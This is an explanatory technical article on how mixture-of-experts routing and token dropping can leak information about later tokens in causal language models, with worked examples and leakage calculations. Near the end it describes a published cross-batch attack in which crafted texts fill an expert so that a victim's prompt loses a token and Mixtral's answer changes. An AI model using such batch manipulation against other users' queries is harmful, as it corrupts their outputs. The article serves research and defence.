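# Information leakage through token dropping and routing in causal language models

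## Background: causal training, routing and dropped tokens

A causal language model predicts each token (a word or a piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Some causal models save computation through routing, which sends different tokens through different parts of the network. Some of these models decide how to process a token by comparing it with other tokens in the same text, including later ones. This leaks a little information about the later text to earlier positions, and the model can learn to use it during training. The benefit disappears during generation because the later text does not exist yet.

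### Predicting the next token

A causal (or autoregressive) language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole text x = (x₁, …, xₙ) is the product of these predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁) = ∏ₜ p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

This factorisation holds for any distribution over texts. A model is causal if its network can use only the tokens from x₁ to xₜ₋₁ when it computes the factor for xₜ.

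Training adjusts the network's weights so that the true next token becomes more probable. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token, and the training loss is the average over positions. In an illustration from the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 after "So long and thanks for". If "all" does come next, the loss there is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82. A hint that raised the probability to 0.88 would cut the loss by ln 2, which is about 0.69, or one bit of information. Since the loss depends only on the probability of the next token, the model can reduce it by learning to use even a faint hint about that token.

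During training the whole text is available, so at every position the model receives the true preceding tokens instead of its own earlier predictions, a practice called teacher forcing. Position 500 does not have to wait for the prediction at position 499, and the network can predict every position in one pass. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer et al., 2017) introduced the transformer, now the standard architecture for large language models, partly to allow this parallel computation. In the earlier recurrent networks, each step needs the result of the previous one, so the number of sequential operations grows with the length of the text, whereas in a transformer's attention layer it is constant.

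Generation has to proceed one token at a time. The model computes a distribution for the next token, the program samples a token from it and appends it to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. Later tokens do not exist yet when the model makes a prediction. In training, however, the arrays that hold the inputs also hold the answers to all the predictions, so something has to stop the model from using later tokens to predict earlier ones.

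### The causal mask

In a transformer, the causal mask prevents each position from using information from later tokens. Each layer turns the vector at every position into a new vector in two stages. The first stage, attention, mixes in information from other positions. For a token at position t, the layer computes a score for every position j by taking the dot product of a "query" vector from t and a "key" vector from j, then dividing by a constant. It turns the scores into weights that sum to one and uses them to compute a weighted sum of the "value" vectors from all positions. The second stage, a feed-forward network, processes the vector at each position separately.

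Unless prevented, attention would also compute scores for later positions, and the model could learn to copy the next token. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, remark that "guessing the next word is pretty simple if you already know it". The remedy, which goes back to Vaswani and colleagues, is to set the score for every later position (j > t) to minus infinity before turning scores into weights. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so these positions get a weight of exactly zero.

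The property that the mask protects is this:

*The output at position t is a function of x₁, …, xₜ alone.*

Suppose that the vector entering a layer at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. Masked attention at position t combines vectors from positions 1 to t, so its result depends only on x₁, …, xₜ. The feed-forward network takes only that result as input, so the layer's output at t also depends only on those tokens. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up to the final output at t, from which the model predicts xₜ₊₁.

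In a causal model, replacing the tokens after position t should not change the output at t, apart from rounding in the arithmetic. The loss from one parallel pass over a text also equals the loss the same model would incur if it processed the text one token at a time, which justifies parallel training. If the model is not causal, the training loss measures performance on an easier task than the one the model will be used for.

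### Mixture-of-experts layers

In an ordinary (dense) transformer, every token goes through the same feed-forward network. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer replaces that network with several networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Fedus, Dean and Zoph (2022) explain in *A Review of Sparse Expert Models in Deep Learning* that the purpose is to increase the number of parameters while keeping the computation per token roughly fixed. One model described below has 143 billion parameters but uses only 9.8 billion for a typical token. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling*, call MoE a leading approach to scaling language models efficiently and cite DeepSeek-V3 as an example.

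A small network called the router picks the experts. Let uₜ be the vector that enters the layer at position t. In the form that Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, give, the layer computes

sᵢ(t) = G(uₜ · eᵢ)

gᵢ(t) = sᵢ(t) if sᵢ(t) is among the K largest of s₁(t), …, s_E(t), and 0 otherwise

hₜ = uₜ + Σᵢ gᵢ(t) · FFNᵢ(uₜ)

Here E is the number of experts, eᵢ is a learned vector that stands for expert i, and G is a function such as the softmax or the sigmoid that turns the dot product into a positive score. The second line keeps the top K scores and sets the rest to zero. These values, called gates, weight the outputs of the chosen experts in the third line. With three experts, scores of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and K = 1, the output is uₜ + 0.7 · FFN₁(uₜ), and the other two experts are not run for this token. The term uₜ is the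 residual connection, which carries the token's vector past the experts unchanged, and the experts' weighted outputs are added to it.

These equations do not ensure that the experts receive equal numbers of tokens. Wang and colleagues identify two problems with an unbalanced load. The first is routing collapse, in which the router sends nearly all tokens to a few experts and the others get too little training to become useful. The second arises in large models, where the experts sit on different processors. A layer is not finished until its busiest expert is, so one overloaded expert can leave the other processors idle. Developers commonly add a term to the training loss that penalises imbalance, but this does not guarantee balance.

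### Capacity and dropped tokens

Many implementations therefore also set a hard limit. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, a design that sends each token to a single expert, worked with chips that need to know the size of every array in advance. They gave each expert a fixed number of places, its capacity:

capacity = (tokens in the batch ÷ number of experts) × capacity factor

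With 1,024 tokens, 64 experts and a capacity factor of 1, each expert has 16 places. A factor of 1.25 raises this to 20, which leaves room for some uneven demand but uses more memory and computation on empty places.

In token dropping, when more tokens are routed to an expert than its capacity allows, the surplus tokens skip that expert. A dropped token stays in the text, so later tokens can still attend to it, and the model still makes a prediction at its position. The token misses only the expert's output in that layer. In the Switch design, this means that hₜ = uₜ, and only the residual connection carries the token forward. In designs that send each token to two experts, a token may skip one and still be processed by the other.

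How often tokens are dropped depends heavily on the model and on how one counts. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus et al.) reports that typically fewer than 1% of tokens were dropped when a balancing penalty was used. *Mixture-of-Experts with Expert Choice Routing* (Zhou, Lei et al., 2022) reports that some experts in such systems could run 20% to 40% over capacity, with balance hardest to achieve early in training. The first figure is a share of all tokens and the second describes the most overloaded experts, so dropping can be rare on average but common at particular experts.

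### Token choice and expert choice

The equations above describe token choice routing: for each token, the layer ranks the experts and takes the best K. Zhou and colleagues proposed to turn the ranking round. In expert choice routing, the layer ranks the tokens for each expert and takes the best k, where

k = N · c / E

N is the number of tokens in the routing pool (the tokens compared with one another), E is the number of experts, and c is the capacity factor, which here equals the average number of experts per token. The survey *The Rise of Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) treats these as the two common categories of routing.

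In an invented example with a pool of four tokens, two experts and c = 1, each expert has room for two tokens.

| Token | Score for expert A | Score for expert B | Token choice (K = 1) | Expert choice (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.5 | 0.3 | A | none |
| old | 0.6 | 0.4 | A | B |
| dog | 0.9 | 0.7 | A | A and B |
| barked | 0.8 | 0.2 | A | A |

In token choice, each token goes to the expert with the highest score in its row. All four tokens score higher for A than for B, so they all choose A. A has room for only two, so the other two are dropped, and B receives none. Which tokens are dropped depends on the order in which the implementation fills A's places.

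In expert choice, each expert takes the two tokens with the highest scores in its column. A takes "dog" and "barked", and B takes "dog" and "old". This fills both experts exactly, but the tokens get unequal treatment, since "dog" goes through two experts and "The" goes through none.

Sun and colleagues compare token choice and expert choice with the same ideal assignment, which would maximise the total score while giving every token the same number of experts and every expert the same number of tokens. The time needed to find this assignment exactly grows as the cube of the number of tokens. Token choice fixes the number of experts per token but only approximately equalises the number of tokens per expert. Expert choice fixes the number of tokens per expert and lets the number of experts per token vary. Sun and colleagues think that giving every token the same number of experts has no practical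 benefit.

In experiments by Zhou and colleagues, expert choice reached the same perplexity (a standard measure of prediction error) as a token choice system with two experts per token in less than half the training steps. Each step of the token choice system also took 20% longer because of its uneven load. Letting the number of experts vary by token also seemed to help. Most tokens went to one or two experts, but 23% went to three or four, and capping the number at two lowered average accuracy on later language tasks by 0.8 points. The 143-billion-parameter model mentioned earlier is also from Zhou and colleagues.

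### Shortcut learning and data leakage

Data leakage occurs when a model has access, in training or testing, to information it will not have in use. For example, a model might learn to diagnose an illness from patient records that already list the drug prescribed for it. Such information can lead a model to learn shortcuts, which *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) defines as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail to transfer to more challenging conditions, such as real-world use. One of the paper's examples is a classifier that detected pneumonia well in X-ray scans from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly in scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and to combine that with how common pneumonia was there.

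Geirhos and colleagues distinguish shortcuts from ordinary overfitting. An overfitted rule works on the training examples but fails on fresh examples of the same kind, so a held-out test set exposes it. A shortcut works on the fresh examples too, so only a test under changed conditions reveals it. Likewise, if developers measure a model's loss on new text but route the tokens as in training, any cue in the routing is still present, and the loss will look just as good. In the X-ray case the cue was in the data, and better data could remove it, whereas a routing cue comes from the architecture, which produces it afresh for every text.

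### What the mask does not cover

The proof that a masked transformer is causal relies on a premise that Jurafsky and Martin state in their chapter on transformers, that attention is the only component that takes in information from other tokens. This is true in a dense transformer, so masking attention is enough to make the model causal. In an MoE layer, whether the premise holds depends on the routing rule.

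In the layer equation, the vector uₜ depends only on tokens up to t because of the causal mask, and so do the expert's output FFNᵢ(uₜ) and the score sᵢ(t). Under token choice without a capacity limit, the gate compares only the scores of a single token, so the layer is causal. Under expert choice, expert i processes token t only if sᵢ(t) is among the k largest scores in the pool, which normally contains the tokens after t. If the last token in the table had scored 0.5 for expert A instead of 0.8, A would have processed "old", two positions earlier. The mask doesn't prevent this because it only restricts attention, and no attention weight changes. A capacity limit can introduce the same dependence into token choice if the implementation lets a later token take a place that an earlier one would otherwise have had.

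Zhou and colleagues acknowledged in their limitations section that expert choice might not immediately apply to autoregressive generation because its selection uses past and future tokens. Wang and colleagues say more directly that expert choice breaks the causal constraint and leaks information about future tokens. The routing decision is only a yes or no for each token and expert, but it determines which computation produces hₜ, and the later layers use hₜ to predict xₜ₊₁.

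## How a dropped or rerouted token reveals what comes later

An invented example of expert-choice routing shows how a model can infer a later token from the routing of an earlier one, and how this helps the model in training but hurts it in generation.

### An expert with two places

Suppose the text "We drank some" is followed by either "tea" or "wine", and the two words are equally likely given the first three tokens. An expert has room for two of the four tokens and takes the two with the highest scores.

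| Token | Score | If "tea" comes next | If "wine" comes next |
|---|---|---|---|
| We | 0.6 | expert takes it | expert takes it |
| drank | 0.3 | expert skips it | expert skips it |
| some | 0.5 | expert takes it | expert skips it |
| tea or wine | 0.2 or 0.9 | expert skips it | expert takes it |

At position 3, the model has to predict the fourth token. The vector that leaves the layer there is one of two:

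h₃ = u₃ + 0.5 · FFN(u₃) if "tea" comes next

h₃ = u₃ if "wine" comes next

Because of the causal mask, u₃ is the same in both cases, so the vectors differ only in whether they contain the expert's output. Suppose the expert's outputs tend to point in a direction along which u₃ has only a small component. The dot product of h₃ with that direction is then large if "tea" comes next and close to zero if "wine" does. Feed-forward networks compute such dot products, so the next layer can learn to raise the probability of "tea" when the dot product is large and of "wine" when it is small.

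Without the cue, the best prediction is 50% for each word, and the loss is −log₂ 0.5 = 1 bit. If the model learns to give 99% to the word that the routing indicates, the loss falls to −log₂ 0.99 = 0.0145 bits, whichever word follows. This removes more than 98% of the loss at this position without the model learning anything about what people drink.

In generation, the program has only "We drank some". Of these three tokens, "We" and "some" have the highest scores, so the expert always takes "some", and the model always gives "tea" 99%. When the true continuation is "wine", the loss is −log₂ 0.01 = 6.64 bits. The expected loss is

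½ · 0.0145 + ½ · 6.64 ≈ 3.3 bits,

which is more than three times the loss of an honest 50/50 guess.

The expected loss would also be 3.3 bits if the expert did not take "some". A different generation program might fill the expert's two places as tokens arrive, giving them to "We" and "drank" and leaving none for "some". The model would then assign "wine" a probability of 99% every time. The loss rises in both cases because the routing at position 3 no longer varies with token 4, but the model still predicts as if it did.

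The fault may be hard to see in the generated text, because each sentence is fluent and only the word frequencies are wrong. Sampling from this model produces "tea" 99 times in 100, although real texts have it only half the time. Even the routing is consistent with training, because "tea" scores low and "some" would have kept its place.

### Why the cue is a shortcut

Let q be the probability the model gives to the word that the routing indicates. The training loss in the example is −log₂ q, and the expected loss in generation is −½ log₂ q − ½ log₂(1 − q).

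| q | Training loss (bits) | Expected generation loss (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.415 | 1.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.152 | 1.74 |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 3.33 |
| 0.999 | 0.0014 | 4.98 |

Each row of this table has a lower training loss than the one above, so training moves the model down the table, and each step makes generation worse. The best value for generation is 0.5, at which the model ignores the cue. Relying on the cue is therefore a shortcut in the sense of Geirhos and colleagues. The loss would still be 0.0145 bits on fresh text routed as in training, so testing on such text would not reveal the problem. Wang and colleagues call future-token leakage fatal partly because it prevents reliable evaluation. *Improving MoE Compute Efficiency by Composing Weight and Data Sparsity* (2026) describes the same mismatch between training and inference for expert choice.

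The blog post *Notes on pretraining parallelisms and failed training runs* accepts that breaking causality is bad but asks, "why is this minor deviation such a big issue?" The example suggests part of the answer, which is that the gain in training cannot exceed the uncertainty about the next token, here 1 bit, while the loss in generation has no upper limit.

But the example is extreme, because its cue is never wrong. Suppose instead that the routing indicates the right word with probability r, and that the model learns to give the indicated word probability r. If r is 0.6, the cue lowers the loss by 0.029 bits in training and raises it by 0.029 bits in generation. If r is 0.9, these figures are 0.53 and 0.74, and if r is 0.99, they are 0.92 and 2.33. The harm at any one position is therefore small when the cue is weak, but exceeds the benefit in training when the cue is reliable. Whether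 the deviation is minor depends on how reliable the cues are in real models.

Several features of real routing weaken the cue. A pool usually holds hundreds or thousands of tokens instead of four. A skipped token shows that enough tokens in the pool scored higher, but not that the next one did. The skipped token may also come after the position where the cue would help, in which case the causal mask prevents that position from attending to it.

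The leak is stronger because a position can also use a hint that appears at an earlier one. If "some" had scored 0.95, the expert would have taken it in both cases, but "wine" would then have displaced "We" instead. In the next layer, position 3 could find the hint at position 1, since the mask allows attention to earlier positions. Because the expert has a fixed number of places, each token it takes always keeps another out. *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts* (2023), a paper on image models, likewise observes that under expert choice, dropping only moves computation from one token to another.

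Router scores also seem to depend strongly on which word a token is. *OpenMoE* (2024), a report on a family of openly released MoE language models, found that a given token went to the same few experts almost regardless of its context. One expert favoured "=", "and" and line breaks, and another took "have", "has" and "had". These preferences settled very early in training and then hardly changed. OpenMoE uses token choice, so this is only indirect evidence about expert choice. If expert-choice routers behave the same way, a high cutoff at an expert would suggest that particular words appear later in the text, and the other layers would have nearly all of training to learn what it means. *OpenMoE* also found the pattern in DeepSeek-MoE but not in Mixtral, perhaps because Mixtral's developers started from a trained dense model.

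### The reader and the sender

A later token's score can affect whether an earlier token is dropped or rerouted, and the layers that process the earlier token's vector can extract information about the later token from this effect. The equations suggest that training directly improves how well these layers extract the information, but doesn't directly improve how well the score conveys it.

For the single expert in the example, the output at position 3 is

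h₃ = u₃ + s(3) · [s(3) ≥ c] · FFN(u₃)

Here s(3) is the score of token 3, and c is the cutoff, the second-highest score in the pool. The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts each weight according to its gradient, which measures how the loss responds to a very small change in that weight.

The weights that detect the expert's output in h₃ have a gradient, because changing them slightly changes the probability of "tea" and therefore the loss. Training will tune these weights to the cue.

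The leaked information comes from the score of token 4, which affects h₃ only through the cutoff c inside the bracket. If the score of "wine" falls from 0.9 to 0.89, the expert still selects "wine" and skips "some", so h₃ does not change. The gradient of h₃ with respect to this score is zero except at an exact tie, where it does not exist. The loss at position 3 therefore does not train the layers that computed the score of token 4 to make that score more revealing.

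Published routing rules have this form. In *Mixture-of-Depths* (Raposo, Ritter and colleagues, 2024), a design in which tokens can skip whole layers, the router's score multiplies the layer's output, which puts the score on the "gradient path". The cutoff appears only in the condition that decides which tokens skip. In *GShard*, a system for training very large translation models, Lepikhin, Lee and colleagues (2020) note that the number of tokens sent to each expert is "not differentiable". To balance the load, they pair this number with the average router score, which has a gradient.

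A detail from image models supports this. In *Scaling Vision with Sparse Mixture of Experts*, Riquelme, Puigcerver and colleagues (2021) considered normalising the scores after picking one expert per token. The remaining score would then always equal 1, so the router could affect the output only by choosing the expert. They note that the router's gradients would be zero almost everywhere.

These equations suggest that training teaches the model to read the cue but not to send it, though none of these papers tested this. A cue can still be informative without being trained to be, like the metal token in the X-ray scans that revealed the hospital. Scores differ from word to word anyway, because experts specialise. The same router vector also scores every token, and the loss at position 3 adjusts that vector through s(3) whenever the expert takes token 3. This changes the score of "wine" too,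 which may accidentally make the cue more or less informative.

The argument holds only for a hard cutoff. In *Mixture of Tokens* (2023), each expert processes a weighted blend of a group of tokens instead of selecting some of them. The weights vary smoothly, so if a blend contained later tokens from the same text, gradients could reach those tokens too. Training could then improve both how the model encodes information in later tokens and how it uses that information at earlier positions. *Mixture of Tokens* prevents this by never grouping two tokens from the same sequence.

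With a hard cutoff, a model probably uses less information than its routing pattern could carry, because no gradient shapes the pattern into an efficient code. But every position in every training text helps train the model to read the pattern.

### When an expert is full

Under token choice, an expert drops tokens only when it is over capacity, and which tokens it drops depends on the implementation. Raposo and colleagues observe that tokens earlier in the sequence or batch often get priority.

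He, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Capacity-Aware Inference*, compared four rules on OLMoE, an open MoE language model. They imposed capacity limits on the trained model and averaged its scores over eight benchmarks. Without a limit, the average was 64.0.

| Which tokens get the places | Can a later token displace an earlier one? | Average at capacity factor 2.0 | Average at capacity factor 1.0 |
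|---|---|---|---|
| The earliest | Not if each token has one expert | 60.8 | 51.8 |
| The latest | Yes | 60.8 | 52.0 |
| A random selection | Yes, by chance | 61.3 | 53.1 |
| The highest-scoring | Yes, if it scores higher | 64.0 | 61.1 |

These numbers show why a developer might want to keep the highest-scoring tokens, although that rule can leak information about later tokens. Leakage is unlikely to explain the advantage here, because He and colleagues added the limits after training, when the model could no longer learn to use the leaked information. A simpler explanation is that the expert's output is multiplied by the token's score, so skipping the expert for a low-scoring token changes that token's vector very little.

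### First come, first served

The Switch design of Fedus and colleagues sends each token to one expert and fills each expert's places from left to right. Whether token t gets a place therefore depends on how many earlier tokens chose the same expert, not on any later tokens. *ST-MoE* (2022), a study of how to train sparse models stably, uses left-to-right order for this reason. According to the paper, in any other order the model could infer from the pattern of drops which tokens occur later.

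When each token is routed to two experts, the usual form of first come, first served no longer prevents leakage from later tokens. The algorithm of Lepikhin and colleagues goes through the tokens in order twice, keeping a running count for each expert. The first pass places every token's first choice, and the second places the second choices in whatever room remains. Riquelme and colleagues describe this order as the default in earlier MoE systems, including Switch.

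Suppose that experts A and B have room for two tokens each, and that tokens 1 and 2 both rank A first and B second. Tokens 1 and 2 fill A in the first pass. If tokens 3 and 4 rank B first, they fill B in the same pass, leaving no room there for tokens 1 and 2 in the second. If tokens 3 and 4 rank A first, they get no place in the first pass because A is full. B is then still empty when the second pass begins, so tokens 1 and 2 are assigned to it. Whether B processes token 2 therefore depends on tokens 3 and 4.

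*Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (Hayes, Shumailov and Yona, 2024) describes the same effect between different users' texts. A text at the front of a batch keeps its first choices but can lose second choices to the texts behind it. The algorithm implies that the effect also occurs within a single text. This would matter in GShard's translation models, which have MoE layers in the decoder, the half that writes the translation one token at a time. GShard also leaves out some second choices at random, more often when their weight is small, which adds noise to the cue. None of these papers measured whether a model learns to use the cue.

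Rerouting raises a similar problem. Fedus and colleagues also designed a scheme called No-Token-Left-Behind, which reroutes tokens from full experts to others with room, repeating this until almost all tokens are placed. If every token tries its first choice before rerouting begins, the experts that still have room depend on what later tokens chose. A rerouted token can then reveal more than a dropped one, since its vector shows which expert processed it and not only whether one did. This too is an inference from the description. Fedus and colleagues were concerned instead that once a network has learned to associate tokens with experts, sending a token elsewhere might make the network perform worse.

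When each expert accepts tokens in order until it is full, the dropped tokens are mostly late ones. *OpenMoE* calls this "Drop-towards-the-End". If the router sends line breaks to one expert and a text begins with many of them, that expert fills up early and drops tokens routed to it later. OpenMoE dropped few tokens on the kinds of text used in pretraining, even beyond position 1,500, but it dropped a large share on multilingual text and instructions. The paper attributes this to the router, which had learned to balance the load on pretraining data and changed little afterwards. Further training on instructions did not noticeably reduce the drops. When the researchers added capacity limits to Mixtral and DeepSeek-MoE, which normally drop nothing, those models also dropped mostly later tokens.

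It is less clear how much this harmed the model's answers. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations, the OpenMoE chat model scored 4.69 on the first turn and 3.26 on the second, and the paper says dropped tokens were probably the cause. But TinyLLaMA, a dense model that has no experts and so cannot drop tokens this way, fell slightly further, from 4.08 to 2.54, so small models can evidently lose this much on a second turn for other reasons. OpenLLaMA, also dense, fell less, from 4.36 to 3.62.

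Kim, Awan and colleagues (2021) point out in *Scalable and Efficient MoE Training for Multitask Multilingual Models* that if experts mostly drop the ends of sequences, they also learn less from them during training.

### Highest score first

Batch prioritized routing, which Riquelme and colleagues introduced for images, sorts all the tokens in a batch by their highest router score before assigning them to experts. Each token in an image model is a small patch of the picture, and the dropped patches are often background. The method lets developers set expert capacity very low. In one test, the model remained competitive with a dense one while its experts processed only 15–30% of the tokens. Causality is not an issue for an image classifier, because it processes the whole image before producing an answer.

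In a causal language model, the same rule leaks information about later tokens. The example with "tea" and "wine" applies unchanged if all four tokens choose the same expert and that expert has two places. *ST-MoE* therefore used the method only in the encoder, the half of the model that reads a complete input text. According to the paper, the model "learns to cheat by using future token information" when the method is used in the decoder.

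The encoder results indicate how much a causal model loses by keeping left-to-right order. *ST-MoE* measured log-perplexity (lower is better) in models with one expert per token.

| Capacity factor | Left to right | Highest score first | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1.428 | 1.409 | 0.019 |
| 1.0 | 1.397 | 1.386 | 0.011 |
| 1.25 | 1.378 | 1.376 | 0.002 |

The advantage of score order almost disappears once there is some spare capacity. Raising the capacity factor from 0.75 to 1.25 while keeping left-to-right order improved the result by 0.050, more than score order did at any setting, although it uses more computation. The gap between the two orders was much wider in the OLMoE comparison, probably because the *ST-MoE* models trained with dropping and could adapt to it, while OLMoE was given capacity limits only after training. For a developer training a new causal model, spare capacity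 is therefore a better way to handle overload than score-based dropping.

Megatron-Core, NVIDIA's library for training large language models, nevertheless includes score-based dropping as a drop policy. A reference page for NVIDIA's related Megatron Bridge library, *bridge.training.utils.moe_token_drop*, warns that dropping tokens "may affect convergence", meaning how well the training loss settles. A developer who watches only for poor convergence would miss a leak, because a leak makes the training loss look better.

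Score-based dropping should leak information more intermittently than expert choice. Tokens compete only at experts that are over capacity, which can be rare in a well-balanced model, whereas under expert choice they always compete at every expert. In some layers of the image models in *From Sparse to Soft Mixtures of Experts*, expert choice left more than 40–50% of tokens without any expert because most experts picked the same tokens.

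### Random order

Kim and colleagues proposed random token selection and built it into Microsoft's DeepSpeed library. When too many tokens choose an expert, the program assigns that expert's places at random. A token's chance of getting a place then depends only, as they write, on "the popularity of that expert among all tokens", and not on the token's position.

Those tokens include the later ones, so random order weakens the cue but doesn't remove it. Suppose tokens 1, 2 and 3 are all routed to an expert with two places, and token 4 is equally likely to be routed there or not. Token 3 gets a place with probability 2/3 if token 4 is routed elsewhere, and 1/2 if it is routed to the same expert. Seeing whether token 3 got a place gives about 0.02 bits of information about token 4, compared with a full bit in the example with score order.

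The model can get more information about token 4 by combining several positions. If token 4 is not routed to the expert, exactly two of the first three tokens get places. If it is, there is an even chance that it takes one of the places, leaving only one for the first three. In the next layer, position 3 can attend to positions 1 and 2 and, in effect, count how many of the three tokens got places. This count yields about 0.31 bits, roughly fifteen times as much as token 3 alone. In a pool of thousands of tokens, a count like this would mostly reflect total demand for the expert and would carry little information about any single token.

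Kim and colleagues compared random order with first come, first served on a translation task. Training converged slowly when the program filled the places in order across the whole batch, faster when it did so within smaller groups, and fastest with random order. They attribute this to removing the bias towards early tokens and to a regularising effect, in which random drops keep the model from depending too closely on particular details. Leakage in the decoder is an unlikely explanation because the cue is so weak, but loss curves alone cannot exclude it. Random order also drops important tokens as readily as unimportant ones, which is consistent with it performing well below score order in the OLMoE comparison.

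### How the batch is arranged

The effect of each rule also depends on which tokens share a pool and in what order the program lists them. Programs often flatten a batch, joining all its sequences into one long list. First come, first served then favours sequences at the top of the list, and Kim and colleagues note that entire sentences further down may get no places. GShard reduces the problem by splitting the batch into groups, each with its own share of every expert's capacity. This also limits which tokens can displace one another.

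With one expert per token, a flattened list does not by itself leak a text's own future. A token's place depends on the sequences above it, which are usually unrelated, and on earlier tokens in its own sequence. But if a program cuts a long document into pieces and lists a later piece above an earlier one, drops in the earlier piece can reflect the text of the later one.

Rules that compare scores are safer when they pool tokens across texts instead of along a single text. *Mixture of Tokens* groups tokens only if they occupy the same position in different sequences, so the pool for position 500 contains the 500th token of each text and nothing from later positions. A program that generates several texts in step can form the same kind of group, but it cannot form a pool that runs along a single text.

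The drawback is that unrelated texts now affect one another. Hayes and colleagues exploited this in an attack on Mixtral, to which they added a capacity limit and first-come dropping. They placed the prompt "Solve the following equation: 1+1=" last in a batch of eight and searched for texts to put ahead of it. After 60 rounds, those texts filled one expert, so that expert dropped one token of the prompt. The model's most likely answer changed from "2" to "1". Losing that expert's output, together with the routing changes this caused in later layers, was enough to change the prediction, even though Mixtral had not been trained to use a missing output as information.

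## How much can leak: two calculations

Two papers calculate how much information about later tokens an expert-choice model can leak. Wang and colleagues find that a fairly small model can leak more than 50 bits per token, over three times what is needed to identify the next token. Sun and colleagues, in an appendix to *Expert Threshold Routing for Autoregressive Language Modeling* (2026), prove that the leak per token shrinks towards zero as the routing pool grows. The two results are compatible because only Sun and colleagues assume a limit on how precisely the network stores its router scores.

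### Counting the possible assignments

As before, N is the number of tokens in the pool and E the number of experts. If K is the average number of experts per token, each expert takes a share R = K/E of the pool, which is k = RN tokens. The number of ways to choose k tokens out of N is the binomial coefficient C(N, k). Each of the E experts makes its own choice, so the layer has C(N, k) to the power E possible assignments. It takes log₂ M bits to single out one of M possibilities, so an assignment can carry

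(E / N) · log₂ C(N, k) bits per token.

The binomial coefficient is a product of k fractions:

C(N, k) = N/k · (N−1)/(k−1) · … · (N−k+1)/1

The first fraction is the smallest, and it is larger than (N−k)/k, which equals (1−R)/R. The whole product is therefore larger than (1−R)/R to the power k. Taking the logarithm and multiplying by E/N, with Ek/N = K, gives the formula of Wang and colleagues:

bits per token per layer > K · log₂((1−R)/R)

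In their example, each token uses 2 of 16 experts on average, so R is 1/8 and (1−R)/R is 7. One layer can then leak more than 2 · log₂ 7 = 5.6 bits per token, and nine layers more than 50. Identifying one token in their vocabulary of about 32,000 takes 15 bits. They conclude that the leak is large enough for each token to determine its successor.

The formula somewhat understates the count. For a large pool, log₂ C(N, k) is close to N · H(R), where H(R) = −R log₂ R − (1−R) log₂(1−R). With R = 1/8, H(R) is 0.544 bits per token for each expert, or 8.7 bits per token for a layer and 78 bits for nine layers.

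### Capacity is not use

Wang and colleagues describe their figure as the maximum that an assignment can carry. It counts every pattern, regardless of cause or frequency. Much of a real pattern reflects the current and earlier tokens. In the example with "tea" and "wine", the expert takes "We" whichever word comes last, so that selection carries no information about later tokens.

Such a count can far exceed the information of interest, as a study of a different kind of leak shows. In *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to reconstruct a text from a record of which experts processed each token. The model they studied, gpt-oss-20b, has 24 layers and sends each token to 4 of 32 experts in each layer, so the same kind of count gives a ceiling of 363 bits per token. When they measured how often each combination of experts occurred, the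 total across the 24 layers was 206 bits, and the true figure is lower because the layers partly repeat one another. Identifying a token in the model's vocabulary of 201,088 takes less than 18 bits, and they warn against reading the 363 bits as "bits of token identity".

Their decoder nevertheless recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages, so a network can learn to extract a lot of information from routing patterns. But the model uses token choice, so the decoder recovered the identities of the tokens being routed, which a causal model is allowed to use. To measure future-token leakage, one has to find how much the routing pattern reveals about later tokens beyond what the earlier tokens already determine.

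### Advice bits

Sun and colleagues make this separation by asking how much information about the future a causal procedure would need to make the same selections as the routing rule. Theorists ask a similar question about online algorithms, which must handle each request before seeing the next. Boyar, Favrholdt and colleagues (2016), in *Online Algorithms with Advice*, describe the aim as measuring how much knowledge of the future an algorithm needs to reach a given level of performance. *Online Computation with Advice* describes a range from no advice, where the algorithm has no information about the future, to enough bits per request to dictate every action.

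For routing, the definition has three parts:

- A selection rule F takes the scores r₁, …, r_N of all the tokens in a pool and returns the set of tokens that an expert will process.
- An encoder looks at all N scores and produces one label A, the advice, from a finite list.
- The advice makes F causal if, at every position t, the scores r₁, …, r_t together with A are enough to determine whether the expert takes token t.

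The leakage of F is log₂ of the smallest number of labels with which this is possible.

In the "tea" and "wine" example, no causal procedure can make the right decision about the third token in both cases without advice, because the three scores available at that point are the same. Two labels, one for each case, are enough. The leakage is log₂ 2 = 1 bit, which is also the most the cue could reduce the loss in that example.

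The measure excludes anything that the earlier scores already determine. It is still a worst-case measure, because it counts the labels that some sequence of scores might require, however rare that sequence is in real text. It also doesn't depend on whether the model can read the advice from the routing.

### A cutoff stored in b bits

Under expert choice, the advice can be very short, because a single threshold determines which tokens an expert takes. If no two scores are equal, the k highest-scoring tokens are exactly those that score at least as high as the k-th, so the k-th highest score can serve as the threshold. In *MoE World Tour*, a series of blog posts, 苏剑林 (Su Jianlin, 2026) reaches the same conclusion by maximising the total score while giving each expert a fixed number of tokens. In the solution, each expert has one threshold and processes every token that scores above it.

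Once the cutoff is known, position t needs only its own score. This gives the theorem that Sun and colleagues prove:

*If the cutoff is stored in b bits, expert choice leaks at most b bits per expert per pool, however many tokens the pool contains.*

To prove this, let the advice be the cutoff. A cutoff stored in b bits has at most 2ᵇ possible values, so the advice needs at most 2ᵇ labels. At each position, the procedure compares the token's score with the cutoff without using any later token. The leakage is therefore at most log₂ 2ᵇ = b bits.

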